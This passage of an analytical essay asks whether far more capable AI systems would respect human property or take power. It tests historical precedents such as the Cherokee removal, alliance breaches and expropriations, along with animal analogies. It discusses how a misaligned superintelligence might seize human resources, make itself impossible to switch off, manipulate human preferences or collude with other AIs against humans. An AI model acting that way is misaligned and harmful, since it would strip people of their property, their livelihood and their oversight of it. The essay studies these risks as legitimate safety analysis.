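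The Norman conquest of England in 1066 partly illustrates this warning. A few thousand Normans and their allies defeated the English army at Hastings. The new rulers then put their own people in charge of land, law and the church, and the old English elite lost most of its power. The Normans still needed English peasants to farm, whereas far more capable AI might be able to replace workers as well as elites.

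### Helpers who became rulers

Some conquerors were already inside the country, or came at the invitation of its leaders. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing, and the Ming general Wu Sangui let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help defeat them. The Manchus took the capital for themselves, and their Qing dynasty ruled China until 1912. The British East India Company began as a trading firm. In 1757 its commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, persuaded the ruler's leading general to change sides and won the Battle of Plassey. The company later collected Bengal's taxes and eventually governed much of India.

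One side can also gain power over another without any fighting. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but so many people depended on him that it could not keep him out. People might likewise keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but be unable to use that right once hospitals, banks and armies depend on the system.

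These stories help us see how a takeover could happen, but they are a poor guide to how likely one is, because they leave out the helpers who never seized power. Most hired soldiers go home, and most trading companies never govern anyone. A fair estimate would have to include these cases too.

### How the aristocracy lost its lead

Suppose AIs respect everyone's property instead of conquering us, so that humans can live on income from what they own. Some writers on AI think the history of the landed aristocracy should make us doubt that this would keep humans in control.

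Before the Industrial Revolution, the main form of capital was farmland, and a small class owned most of it and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries of industrialisation, the aristocracy had become a minor force in most industrial countries, even though one might expect people who already had capital to gain the most from the enormous investment that factories, canals and railways required. Revolutions explain this decline in some countries, but it also happened in countries that had none.

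Landed elites declined partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Farms produced a fairly steady income that was hard to multiply, while a successful factory owner could use the profits to build more factories. Some industrialists started with a small loan and soon became richer than families that had owned land for centuries. AI could similarly make computing power or AI systems more valuable to own than houses, land or shares in older companies.

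An aristocrat could in principle have avoided the problem by buying a small share of everything, but this is hard in practice because much of the growth comes from firms that are new, private or not yet founded. Even today, someone who buys a stock market index fund owns mostly established companies and little of the start-ups that might replace them. Some new firms also need so little outside money that their founders can keep most of the shares.

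Landowners also failed to capture all the gains from the assets they did own. A landlord knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield and could set a rent that took most of the surplus, but had little idea what the field was worth as the site of a mill. Competition with other landowners also held down the rent, so the mill owner kept much of the profit and could invest it. AIs that earned money under human ownership could build up capital in the same way, unless humans managed to take all the surplus.

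A simple calculation shows how quickly this leakage adds up. Suppose the original owners start with all the wealth, and the economy then doubles ten times. In each doubling, half of the new wealth goes to everyone who already owns something, in proportion to their holdings, and the other half goes to newcomers. The original owners reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 50 percent while the economy grows by 100 percent. After ten doublings their share is

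(1.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, or about 6 percent.

If existing owners captured 90 percent of the new wealth each time the economy doubled, the original owners would still hold about 60 percent of all wealth after ten doublings. In a faster-growing economy the doublings come sooner, so their share also falls sooner.

Even owning a large share of a company may not bring much control. Shareholders usually know far less about the company than its managers do, and each has little to gain from monitoring them. If the managers were AIs that worked faster than people and understood the business much better, human owners might approve decisions they could not judge, and so lose control of a company they still mostly owned.

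### Losing power and losing a living

An obvious reply is that many heirs of the European nobility are still rich. A family whose ancestors ran a county may now have no political power but still have a large house, good medical care and more comforts than any medieval lord. If the elites who lost power in the Industrial Revolution ended up this well off, people might be happy to lose power to AI in the same way.

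The examples that come to mind are often British, though, and British peers were an unusually small group. In 1707 there were only 168 English peers and 154 Scottish ones, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles. Revolutionaries in France and Russia seized noble estates, and many minor nobles elsewhere became ordinary citizens. The heirs who are still rich are also the easiest to notice. To judge how well the nobility did as a whole, we would have to trace the descendants of all those families, including the ones who lost everything.

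But the argument about the aristocracy is mainly about relative power, which a group can lose while its members grow richer. In the calculation above, the original owners' share falls to 6 percent, but the economy grows to 1,024 times its original size, so they end up about 58 times as rich. By Hanson's reasoning about seizures, the smaller share might even make them safer.

A loss of relative power could lead to a loss of livelihood through politics or prices. Owners with little influence depend on rules that others can change, as happened to Russian landowners in 1917. People also need land, food and energy, and AIs might want the land and energy too. If competition from much richer AIs raised the price of energy a hundredfold, someone whose wealth had grown 58-fold could afford less energy than before, even though nobody had taken anything from them.

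## The view that no human case applies: comparisons with animals

Some writers on AI think dealings between people are the wrong kind of evidence about living with far more capable AI, because all the parties had human brains and wanted much the same things. When Cortés landed in Mexico, the two sides knew very little about each other, yet they were soon exchanging gifts and bargaining through interpreters. Both already knew what a ruler, an ally and a tribute payment were. A far more capable AI might differ from us as much as we differ from other species, and then the closest precedent would be the way people treat animals.

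In the AXRP interview, Filan described the objection as a comparison between humans and tigers, not between clever humans and less clever ones. People cage tigers and take their land when they have a better use for it. If this is the right comparison, it undermines Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors as much as Hanson's argument from retired people.

### A city owned by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) make this kind of argument in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The human residents must obey and use the property for the mice's benefit.

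Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They think the arrangement looks so unstable that its outcome is roughly predictable, though not certain, even if nobody could say in advance when it would come or what form of government would follow. They likewise expect AIs to end up with almost all the real power in a world where humans own nearly everything but AIs are far more capable.

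Something a little like the mouse city has existed on a small scale. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her dog. A judge cut this to $2 million, but the dog still lived comfortably. Children also inherit fortunes they can't manage, and the adults in charge usually leave the money alone because a court might punish them for taking it. So owners don't need to run or defend their property themselves, as long as someone capable wants to protect them. The mice have no such protector, and it is unclear whether humans would have one.

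### Taking eggs from a hen

Assadi thinks that AIs would protect human property partly because any AI that took it would alarm the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief. AIs might likewise consistently respect each other's property rights while ignoring those of humans. Two AIs could promise to negotiate before touching each other's things without also agreeing that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they would learn little from how another AI treated people.

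Hanson's argument relies on the fear that one seizure will lead to others. The farmer runs almost no such risk when he takes the hen's eggs, so even a few are worth taking. If AIs saw humans as the neighbours see the hen, they would have just as little to fear from taking what humans have.

When a man takes his hen's eggs, his neighbours see him using his own property, because the hen never owned the eggs. If he took eggs from the barn next door, they would call him a thief. Humans are more like the owner of that barn, since their names are in the land registers and on the share certificates. An AI that had bought a factory from a human would own it only because the human had owned it before. If AIs declared human ownership invalid, they would have to explain why the things they had bought from humans were still theirs.

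AIs could probably find a workable rule, such as cancelling only what humans still held on a certain date. But they would have to agree on it, and each AI would want a version that suited its own holdings. The hen example shows that a working system of property can exclude some creatures, but it is weaker evidence that AIs would find it easy to expel owners who were already part of the system.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people did not respect the dodo's property rights, and that until fairly recently people did not respect the property of other cultures either. The second point is an argument from human history, so even Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat human cases as entirely irrelevant.

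### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that AIs will trade with us often hear the reply that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees with the usual explanation for this, which is that ants are so weak that we could take whatever they have. She thinks the valuable thing ants could offer is work, and we can't take most of that by force. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects away from crops, look for smoke inside walls and carry glue to a crack. They could also agree to stay out of our kitchens.

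Grace estimated the cost of hiring ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they will eat sugar. She allowed $5, since ants might need something better than what they get from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it clears a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could then keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. These figures are guesses, but sweeping floors is also one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

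Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what work we want done, such as cleaning a pipe, or offer to pay them for it. Ants may also be unable to understand payment or to keep a promise for even five minutes. AI systems can talk to us, so this communication obstacle would not exist between them and people. The analogy therefore fails Bartha's test, because the mechanism that explains the known case is missing from the new one.

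Grace doubts that trade would be impossible just because an AI could have concepts that no human could follow. She argues that we would gain a lot just from being able to tell ants to go somewhere else or be killed. Assadi accepts her argument and extended it to mosquitoes in the AXRP interview, saying he would happily give them fake blood if they agreed to stop biting.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do. An AI that learned to talk to ants might even want to trade with them for longer than with us. She also accepts that a creature nobody can talk to is useless in practice, so ants might still show how the strong treat the useless. But she points out that even an unskilled creature has something to trade if it can understand a request, because it can move out of the way.

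This may not protect people very well. A householder has no reason to pay ants more to leave than it would cost to get rid of them. An AI that wanted someone's land might likewise offer the owner no more than it would lose by removing them by force, including any harm to its reputation. As the capability gap widened, the AI would lose less by using force, and people's protection would have to depend more on its concern for its reputation.

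### Animals that do understand us

Grace's explanation works less well for animals that can understand us. Dogs can learn dozens of words and know that sitting on command may earn them a treat. Some monkeys in Bali seem to grasp exchange, since they steal tourists' belongings and hand them back for food.

Yet people rarely pay animals in any serious sense. A dog that stars in films may earn millions for its owner but still gets only food and affection. If a dog won't do what people want, they train it or breed a more obedient one rather than negotiate its wages. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into animals eager to please them. A far more capable AI that could talk to us might similarly prefer to change what people want, or to replace them, instead of offering a better deal.

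One could reply that we would trade more with dogs if we didn't communicate with them so badly. Many owners would gladly give a dog something in return for not eating things that make it ill. But a dog's comfort still depends mostly on its owner's affection, because the dog can't leave to work for someone else.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why this matters using David Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal. England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Without trade, each country makes one unit of each good, and together they spend 220 + 170 = 390 hours. If England instead makes both units of cloth and Portugal makes both units of wine, they spend 200 + 160 = 360.

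Both countries benefit because either could refuse a bad deal and go back to making everything itself. If the ruler of England conquered Portugal, specialising would still save 30 hours, but the Portuguese would share in the benefit only if the ruler wanted them to. Horses have always been in the position of the conquered Portuguese, because they never chose to work for people and could not leave. In the discussion below the essay, readers put the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million more recently. One reader suggested that people keep horses now because they enjoy riding them.

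Unlike horses, people could collectively refuse to work. In Thompson's scenario, a superintelligence is so strong that humans are trapped, but they can threaten to produce only enough to survive on. That would leave nothing worth stealing, so a patient superintelligence does better by paying in advance for what it wants. But the essay on horses suggests that a superintelligence could probably force people to produce whatever it wanted. The threat would also fail if machines could make the same goods more cheaply.

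### Assadi and Filan on reciprocity

In the AXRP interview, Assadi argued that parties who start out in the same system of property get whatever rights they can understand. The ice cream seller doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, but he is protected because he understands simple ownership. Ants understand no form of property, so they get no rights. Filan replied that people kill animals even though animals do, in some sense, understand "please don't kill me".

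Assadi answered that animals don't reciprocate. They kill other animals all the time, and hogs, cattle and horses sometimes kill people. Chickens don't, but he thought this was only because they are so weak. He was similarly pessimistic about what AIs would do to humans who routinely killed AIs. He thought many more people might be vegetarian if animals weren't violent to each other, though he admitted he had no idea what would really happen.

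Filan thought this was the wrong kind of reciprocity. In Assadi's argument, AIs spare humans because they worry about how still more capable AIs will later treat them. By the same reasoning, people should spare pigs because they worry about how AIs will later treat people. Assadi agreed that people have not done this. He said that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that more capable ones are coming, and that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have thought a great deal about future AIs, and he believed most of them were not vegetarian.

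This is a problem for Assadi, because fear of setting a bad example has had little visible effect here. But it isn't a close test of his argument, because one person who gives up pork has almost no influence on how AIs will behave decades later. An AI that seized a human company would be acting in front of other AIs it dealt with every day, and they could respond at once.

Assadi also said that people have an unusually strong reason to kill pigs, since almost nothing else in the universe is as good to eat. An AI would gain very little from the matter in human bodies, because most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies. Filan agreed, but pointed out that people need some of that matter to stay alive.

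### Would the same reason exclude humans?

Courts have also used reciprocity as a reason to deny rights to animals. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2014), the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, decided that a chimpanzee named Tommy was not a "person" who could challenge his confinement. The judges reasoned that society grants rights to its members in exchange for their agreement to accept responsibilities.

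New York's highest court later reached the same result for Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), writing for the majority, accepted that elephants are intelligent but said that this did not decide the case. She reasoned that corporations can bear legal duties, whereas animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively".

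Humans would pass this test however capable AI became, because they could still sign contracts and pay damages. Critics of the chimpanzee decisions objected that human infants can't bear duties either, a problem that came up in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2018). The word "collectively" suggests the answer that infants belong to a species whose members generally can bear duties. If AIs reasoned this way, they would judge humans as a group, so even people who could not keep an agreement would be safe.

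But DiFiore's other reasons are less comforting. She wrote that the law protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans". AIs could likewise protect only AIs, because they are AIs, and then humans could not qualify by keeping their promises. She also warned that rights for elephants could disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, so the benefits people get from using animals counted against the elephant. If AIs came to depend on taking what humans owned, they might similarly decide that human rights would be too disruptive.

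A similar question arises in contractarianism, the theory that bases moral rules on what self-interested people would agree to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such people have reason to include only those who can both benefit from cooperation and give benefits in return. This test is harder to pass than the one the New York courts used, because someone can keep every promise and still have nothing that others want. The theory has trouble explaining what society owes to people with very severe disabilities, and it would have the same trouble with humans once AIs no longer needed anything from them.

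So reciprocity does not exclude humans if it only means keeping agreements, but it might if it also means being useful. Those who can't reciprocate may still be protected by someone else's agreement. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make a deal with Jane only if she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Some AIs might insist on similar protection for humans. But Rosko is protected only because Bob cares about him, and Bob might drop the condition if keeping it meant giving up too much.

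### Where the comparison breaks down

Our treatment of animals shows that a weaker party can be useful, and even understand instructions, without getting much say in how others treat it. That should worry anyone who thinks humans will be safe simply because AIs can talk to us. But humans differ from animals in ways that could matter a lot.

Humans can make, understand and keep contracts, and can complain when someone breaks one. They also already own the property and run the courts, so AIs would have to overturn an existing system to exclude them, whereas animals never had a part in human government to lose. People would still understand a rule against theft even if some future leap in coordination were as far beyond us as language is beyond ants.

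Humans also build the AI, so for now the comparison with animals fits better the other way round, with AI in the animals' place. Companies own AI systems, train them to behave as customers like and replace those that don't, much as breeders do with dogs. Breeders have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, and AI companies may likewise get traits they did not intend. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses the human treatment of animals as a model for the risks of superintelligence. It proposes a "Shepherd Test", which an AI would pass if it recognised the ethical risks of domesticating humans, for example by manipulating their preferences, and actively avoided doing so. Such a test would be useful if people could still change an AI that failed it. But AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, so humans may not be the main builders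 for long.

The comparison also depends on which animal we choose. People have wiped out the dodo and raise chickens by the billion, but most countries have stopped commercial whaling, and many dogs sleep on their owners' beds. These differences largely reflect what people like to eat, use or look at, and an AI need not share those tastes. Anyone who rejects human precedents because every party was human should also be careful with animal precedents, since the stronger party in them was always human.

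### Arguing without precedents

If neither kind of precedent applies, we cannot draw hope from the security of retired people or fear from the fall of Tenochtitlan. We would have to argue directly from what AIs would want and could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be much the same without the comparisons to mice and a hen. They expect AIs to want resources for their own purposes. They think AIs could reach agreements that left humans out, and that humans would be too weak to deter theft. If all of this is true, AIs would have little reason to leave human property alone.

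Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Thompson argues from incentives and assumes a misaligned superintelligence stronger than people, but expects it to take only some of what people make. They differ mainly because Thompson's superintelligence wants human output and loses income if it takes too much, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to have nothing worth trading for. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on how cheaply machines could replace human work, and we can't learn that from the Aztecs or from ants.

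Direct arguments can be fragile, since changing one assumption may reverse the conclusion and there is no past outcome to check it against. So it would probably be a mistake to discard the human cases entirely. A commitment problem can arise between any two parties, human or not, that have goals and can't bind their future selves. The removal of the Cherokee can help us see how such a problem develops, even if we can't use it to estimate how often AIs would break their promises.

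## What the record shows about treaties and seizures when one side weakens

A writer will expect whatever happened in the example they pick, such as broken promises if they pick the Cherokee or kept ones if they pick retired people. Some political scientists and economic historians have reduced this problem by collecting every case they could find of a certain kind, such as alliances that faced a war or seizures of foreign companies, and counting the outcomes. They were not writing about AI, so at least they did not choose their cases to support a view about it.

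### Allies in wartime

Two states that sign an alliance usually mean to help each other, but one of them may have grown much stronger or weaker by the time a war comes. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds reports that states kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

Leeds then asked what explained the other quarter. Alliances are burdensome, so leaders have little reason to sign one they expect to break. She therefore expected breaches mainly from states that would suffer little for them or whose situation had changed since they signed. The data supported both ideas. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate their alliances, and a change in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted breach. *Terminating Alliances* (Leeds and Savun, 2007) found that states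 were more likely to abandon an alliance altogether for opportunistic reasons after a change that affected its value, such as a shift in international power.

The 75 percent figure is fairly reassuring, but the pattern of breaches is not. Major powers whose position had changed since they signed were especially likely to break their promises, and an AI that had grown far more capable than its human partners would resemble such a power. But Leeds's finding covers losses of power as well as gains. A state that has become too weak to fight may fail its ally because it can't help, which tells us little about how strong states treat a weakening partner.

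Other researchers dispute the claim that democracies are more reliable allies. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, the political scientists Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler argue that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to escape the commitment, not on domestic institutions. If they are right, a state's incentives to break a promise may be a better guide to whether it will keep it than its political system.

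Estimates of how often allies keep their word vary widely, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) reviews this work for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Early studies measured only whether states joined their allies in a war, and found that they did so in about a quarter of cases. But many alliances don't require members to join every war. Some commit them only to stay neutral or consult each other, and others cover only certain enemies. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, obliged the United States to defend members only against communist aggression, so that treaty did not require it to help Pakistan against India in 1971. When Leeds and her colleagues compared what states did with what each treaty promised, they found that allies kept their commitments in 74.5 percent of cases.

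The record since 1945 looks worse. Storm cites a study by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann that found a fulfillment rate of only 50 percent for 1816 to 2003. The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank, quotes rates of 66 percent before the Second World War and 22 percent after it. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two hundred years. It also finds a lower rate after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, though a few closely related cases account for the low rate in that group.

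All these counts have a bias that Storm thinks makes alliances look less reliable than they are. The counts include only alliances that faced a war, and an enemy is less likely to attack a country whose allies will obviously defend it. Suppose there are 100 alliances, of which 80 are reliable. Enemies can mostly tell which ones, so they attack 5 percent of the reliable alliances and half of the others. That makes 4 attacks on reliable alliances and 10 on unreliable ones. A researcher who looked only at the wars would find that allies kept their promises in 4 cases out of 14, or 29 percent, although 80 percent of the alliances were reliable.

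The usual definition of keeping a promise is also narrow, because it requires a state to enter the war. In 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held, the United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys but did not fight. Storm uses this case to question whether such help should count as a violation.

### Six hundred treaties with a growing power

Most alliances join states that need each other. Treaties between the United States and American Indian nations are closer to the situation that worries people about AI, because one side became steadily stronger for more than a century. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed about 600 of these agreements, from 1784 to 1911, in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012).

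Spirling wanted to measure how harsh each treaty was without relying on a historian's impression. He compared the treaties by the short runs of characters they shared, including runs that cross from one word into the next. This method takes account of word order, so it can distinguish "the tribe shall pay the United States" from "the United States shall pay the tribe", which a simple word count would treat as identical. A statistical procedure then placed the treaties along the line that best captured how they differed. He looked at well-known examples and saw that the line ran from mild terms to harsh ones.

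Historians often treat 1871 as a turning point, because the president lost the power to negotiate treaties with Indian nations that year and the House of Representatives gained more say. In his own summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling says there is little evidence that this changed the terms in practice. The important change came about fifty years earlier, in the 1820s, when treaty terms became much harsher for Indian nations as the United States grew stronger and they grew weaker. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, particular institutions make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

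Hanson and Assadi both expect shared institutions to protect the weak, but they have in mind institutions that the strong also use among themselves. Spirling's finding doesn't test those. The reform of 1871 only changed which Americans handled the agreements. It gave Indian nations no votes and no way to enforce a promise, so it was never likely to help them much.

The treaties also show only what the United States demanded and promised, and Spirling notes that it did not always keep its promises. American law let the nations sell land only to the federal government, so they had few ways to hold out for a better offer, even without the threat of force.

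### The Cherokee and the farming policy

In 1785 and 1791 the Cherokee, whose land lay mostly in what are now Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina, signed treaties that set a boundary with the United States. The 1791 treaty guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. The new government struggled to keep its citizens from crossing such boundaries. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* (Crepelle, 2025) describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, but more arrived. By 1786 the Cherokee, Shawnee, Delaware and several other nations had responded by forming an alliance, the United Indian Nations.

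At that time such an alliance could do real damage. Warriors from the northern nations defeated one American army in 1790 and destroyed much of another in 1791. In a letter to David Campbell in March 1792, Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, worried that seizures of Indian land could start an expensive war.

By 1803 Jefferson was president and the balance of power had shifted. In a letter *To Benjamin Hawkins*, the government's agent among the southern nations, he wrote that Indians who took up farming and household manufacture could live on much less land, while a growing population of settlers wanted more. He concluded that both sides would gain from a sale. Assadi contrasts this policy with Andrew Jackson's and argues that Jefferson's was working.

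Jefferson described the policy more bluntly in a private letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory. Government trading houses would drive out private traders by selling goods at cost. Jefferson would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts there, because those who could not pay would agree to give up land. He expected the Indians to eventually become American citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. He wrote that they must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If any tribe went to war, he wrote, the United States should seize its whole country as "an example to others".

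Jefferson also thought about reputation, but he wanted to be known for ruthlessness as well as fair dealing. Assadi assumes that seizing one group's property makes everyone else harder to deal with, whereas Jefferson expected that seizing one tribe's land would make the others easier to deal with if they were weak enough to be afraid.

In the AXRP interview, Assadi called Jefferson's plan a semi-coerced sale and said it was economically rational, though he does not claim it was just. But the plan was weak even on its own terms, because it assumed that successful farmers would keep selling land. The Cherokee did become successful farmers. In *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, Wishart (1995) found from the statistical record that most Cherokee households were producing more food than they needed. The Cherokee also built roads and mills, developed a written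 language, published a newspaper and wrote a constitution modelled on the American one. By 1819 they had given up most of their original territory, and after that they refused to sell any more.

The history *Cherokee Removal* notes that the success of the Cherokee made many white settlers and their leaders more determined to remove them, because it meant the Cherokee would stay. Supporters of removal claimed there was little evidence of Cherokee progress. Being productive does not seem to have protected the Cherokee, since their neighbours wanted their land.

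### From the courtroom to removal

The federal government had also promised the same land to Georgia. In 1802 the state gave up its claims to territory further west, and in return the government agreed to buy out the Indian nations in Georgia once it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. When the Cherokee stopped selling, the government could not satisfy both sides. Georgia declared that its own laws applied on Cherokee land, and prospectors rushed in after gold was discovered in 1829. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by only five votes in the House. The act allowed President Jackson to negotiate the exchange of eastern Indian land for land beyond the Mississippi.

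The Cherokee challenged Georgia's laws in court. The state had made it a crime for white people to live on Cherokee land without a state licence, and it sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years of hard labour for doing so. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court decided that the Cherokee were a distinct community and that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The Cherokee had won their case under treaties signed by the United States, which was trying to move them.

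The ruling in Worcester v. Georgia did the Cherokees little good. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833 and gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. President Jackson did not try to stop it. In December 1835 federal officials signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority from their government. The group agreed to give up all the remaining eastern land for $5 million. The elected chief, John Ross, protested with a petition with about 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees and sent them west. Historians usually put the number of deaths at about 4,000.

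The government thus used another treaty to break its earlier ones. AIs that took contracts seriously might treat people similarly if they could always find someone willing to sign for everyone else.

### Was removal irrational?

Assadi accepts that the Cherokee lost almost everything, but he denies that this tells us much about rational AIs. He thinks removal was a mistake even for the United States' own interests, because of the distrust that followed among other nations, and he blames it on racism and the government's inability to police its settlers.

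Removal was expensive. In *The price of Cherokee removal*, Gregg and Wishart (2012) estimated the costs and who bore them. The largest cost was the value of land for which the Cherokee were not paid, followed by their lost farm output. American taxpayers paid about 44 percent of the total. Gregg and Wishart also think considerably fewer than 4,000 people died, but even so, the burden on the Cherokee, relative to a year's income, was greater than that of any major war on Americans. According to an exhibit on the history site Bunk, removing all the eastern nations took nine presidencies and cost more than 40 times the original estimate.

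People could have foreseen some of this. In May 1828 the Cherokee Phoenix, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper, took a federal official's estimate that removing the Chickasaw would cost $494,750 and used the same method to calculate the cost of removing the Cherokee.

But taxpayers across the country paid for the soldiers and wagons, while the winners of Georgia's lottery got farms. Further west, planters took over land that other nations had been forced to leave, and Bunk says Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per head than any other states. Enslaved people did the work that made these fortunes. A policy can be bad for a country as a whole and still make sense for the people who push for it, so Assadi doesn't need to suppose anyone was irrational. The same could happen among AIs, because one that seized a valuable mine from its human owners would keep the whole mine but share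 the damage to trust in property with every other owner.

Assadi's answer to this problem is policing, which he also hopes for among AIs. In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson. Assadi agreed, and said this reflected a bad political system or voters with bad preferences.

The timing doesn't fit Assadi's account of lost trust very well, although the alliance of 1786 shows that broken promises could unite other nations against the United States. The most expensive war of the removal period, fought against the Seminoles of Florida from 1835 to 1842, broke out the day before the Treaty of New Echota was signed, and the Seminoles were resisting their own removal. Later wars on the Great Plains followed the arrival of settlers, gold prospectors and railways, any of which might have led to fighting even if Georgia had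 left the Cherokee alone.

Other nations also went on signing treaties. American Indian magazine's *1871* counts about 368 that the United States ratified between 1778 and 1868, the last of them thirty years after the Cherokee removal. Spirling found that the terms became worse for the nations that signed, whereas the government would have had to offer better terms if distrust had given them much leverage. We can't tell what the terms would have been if Jackson had kept his word, and there might have been fewer wars. But the simplest reading is that other nations did distrust the United States and became less and less able to punish it for breaking its word.

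Federal officials liked treaties partly because they were cheaper than war, as Bunk notes in another piece, but the threat of violence always backed them. Crepelle adds in *Reservations and Federal Power* that the House could end treaty-making because the federal government had grown much stronger. So the United States kept using treaties as long as taking land by force cost more.

Research on modern alliances also gives Assadi only partial support. *Previous commitments & future promises* notes that few scholars have examined how breaking one commitment affects a state's ability to make others. Gibler did so in 2008 and found that leaders with a record of breaking alliances were less likely to form new ones. But Henry, in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, argues that abandoning one ally need not alarm the rest. Allies who fear being dragged into a war more than being abandoned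 may welcome the decision, and even praise it, because it makes them safer.

### What happens once the mine is built

Governments have also seized a great deal of property from foreign companies, and the weaker party in these cases is often a rich corporation. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how such a company loses its strength, a process he called the *obsolescing bargain*.

Suppose a company is considering spending $1 billion on a copper mine that will earn $200 million a year after running costs. The government wants the mine, and the company can still invest elsewhere, so the government might agree to take only $50 million a year in tax. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and will do better to keep operating than to leave as long as it keeps any of the earnings. The government can then raise the tax to almost $200 million. If local engineers have learned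 to run the mine by then, the government may no longer need the company and can take everything.

The company has weakened its own position just by doing what it agreed to do. The same could happen to people with AI. They are paying for the chips, power stations and research that make AI systems more capable, and once these exist, the systems may no longer need the people who paid for them.

Stephen Kobrin, who studies international business, counted how often governments in developing countries forced foreign owners to give up their companies. He found 511 such acts in 76 countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 firms. When a government took several firms from the same industry in the same year, he counted that as one act. A few governments, often after a revolution, took foreign firms of nearly every kind. Most were selective, taking mines, oil fields, banks and electricity companies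 but usually leaving alone the factories that depended on a parent company for new technology or for customers abroad. The 1,535 firms taken were a small share of all the foreign firms in these countries.

This pattern fits Vernon's explanation well. The safest companies kept providing something the government could not get without them, and a company whose mine was already running had very little of that to offer. The pattern supports Salib and Goldstein, who rely on the value of future trade, more than Assadi, who thinks owners would be safe even with nothing left to offer.

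Assadi cites War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks took nearly everything and the economy collapsed. But most of the governments in Kobrin's data took only a few industries and suffered nothing comparable. In 1971 Chile nationalised its big American-owned copper mines and at first paid the owners almost nothing. The military government that seized power two years later strongly favoured private business and handed back many other firms. It kept the mines but compensated the copper companies, and foreign firms later invested heavily in new mines.

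Whether a seizure is total or selective depends on whose property we count. If AIs owned 95 percent of everything and took the remaining 5 percent from humans, the seizure would be total for humans, which Assadi considers ruinous. For the economy as a whole, it would be selective, and many governments have survived seizures of that kind.

Seizures of foreign firms peaked in the mid-1970s and became rare in the 1980s. One explanation is that governments had learned to get most of the money through taxes and regulation, which frightened investors less. Another is that they badly needed foreign capital after the debt crisis of 1982. So worry about scaring off investors probably restrained governments, but mainly when they wanted new investment.

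### Who was frightened when Henry VIII took the monasteries?

Hanson and Assadi both rely on the idea that taking from one group frightens other owners. Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came for". Niemöller had at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when the persecution spread further than he had expected, to Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

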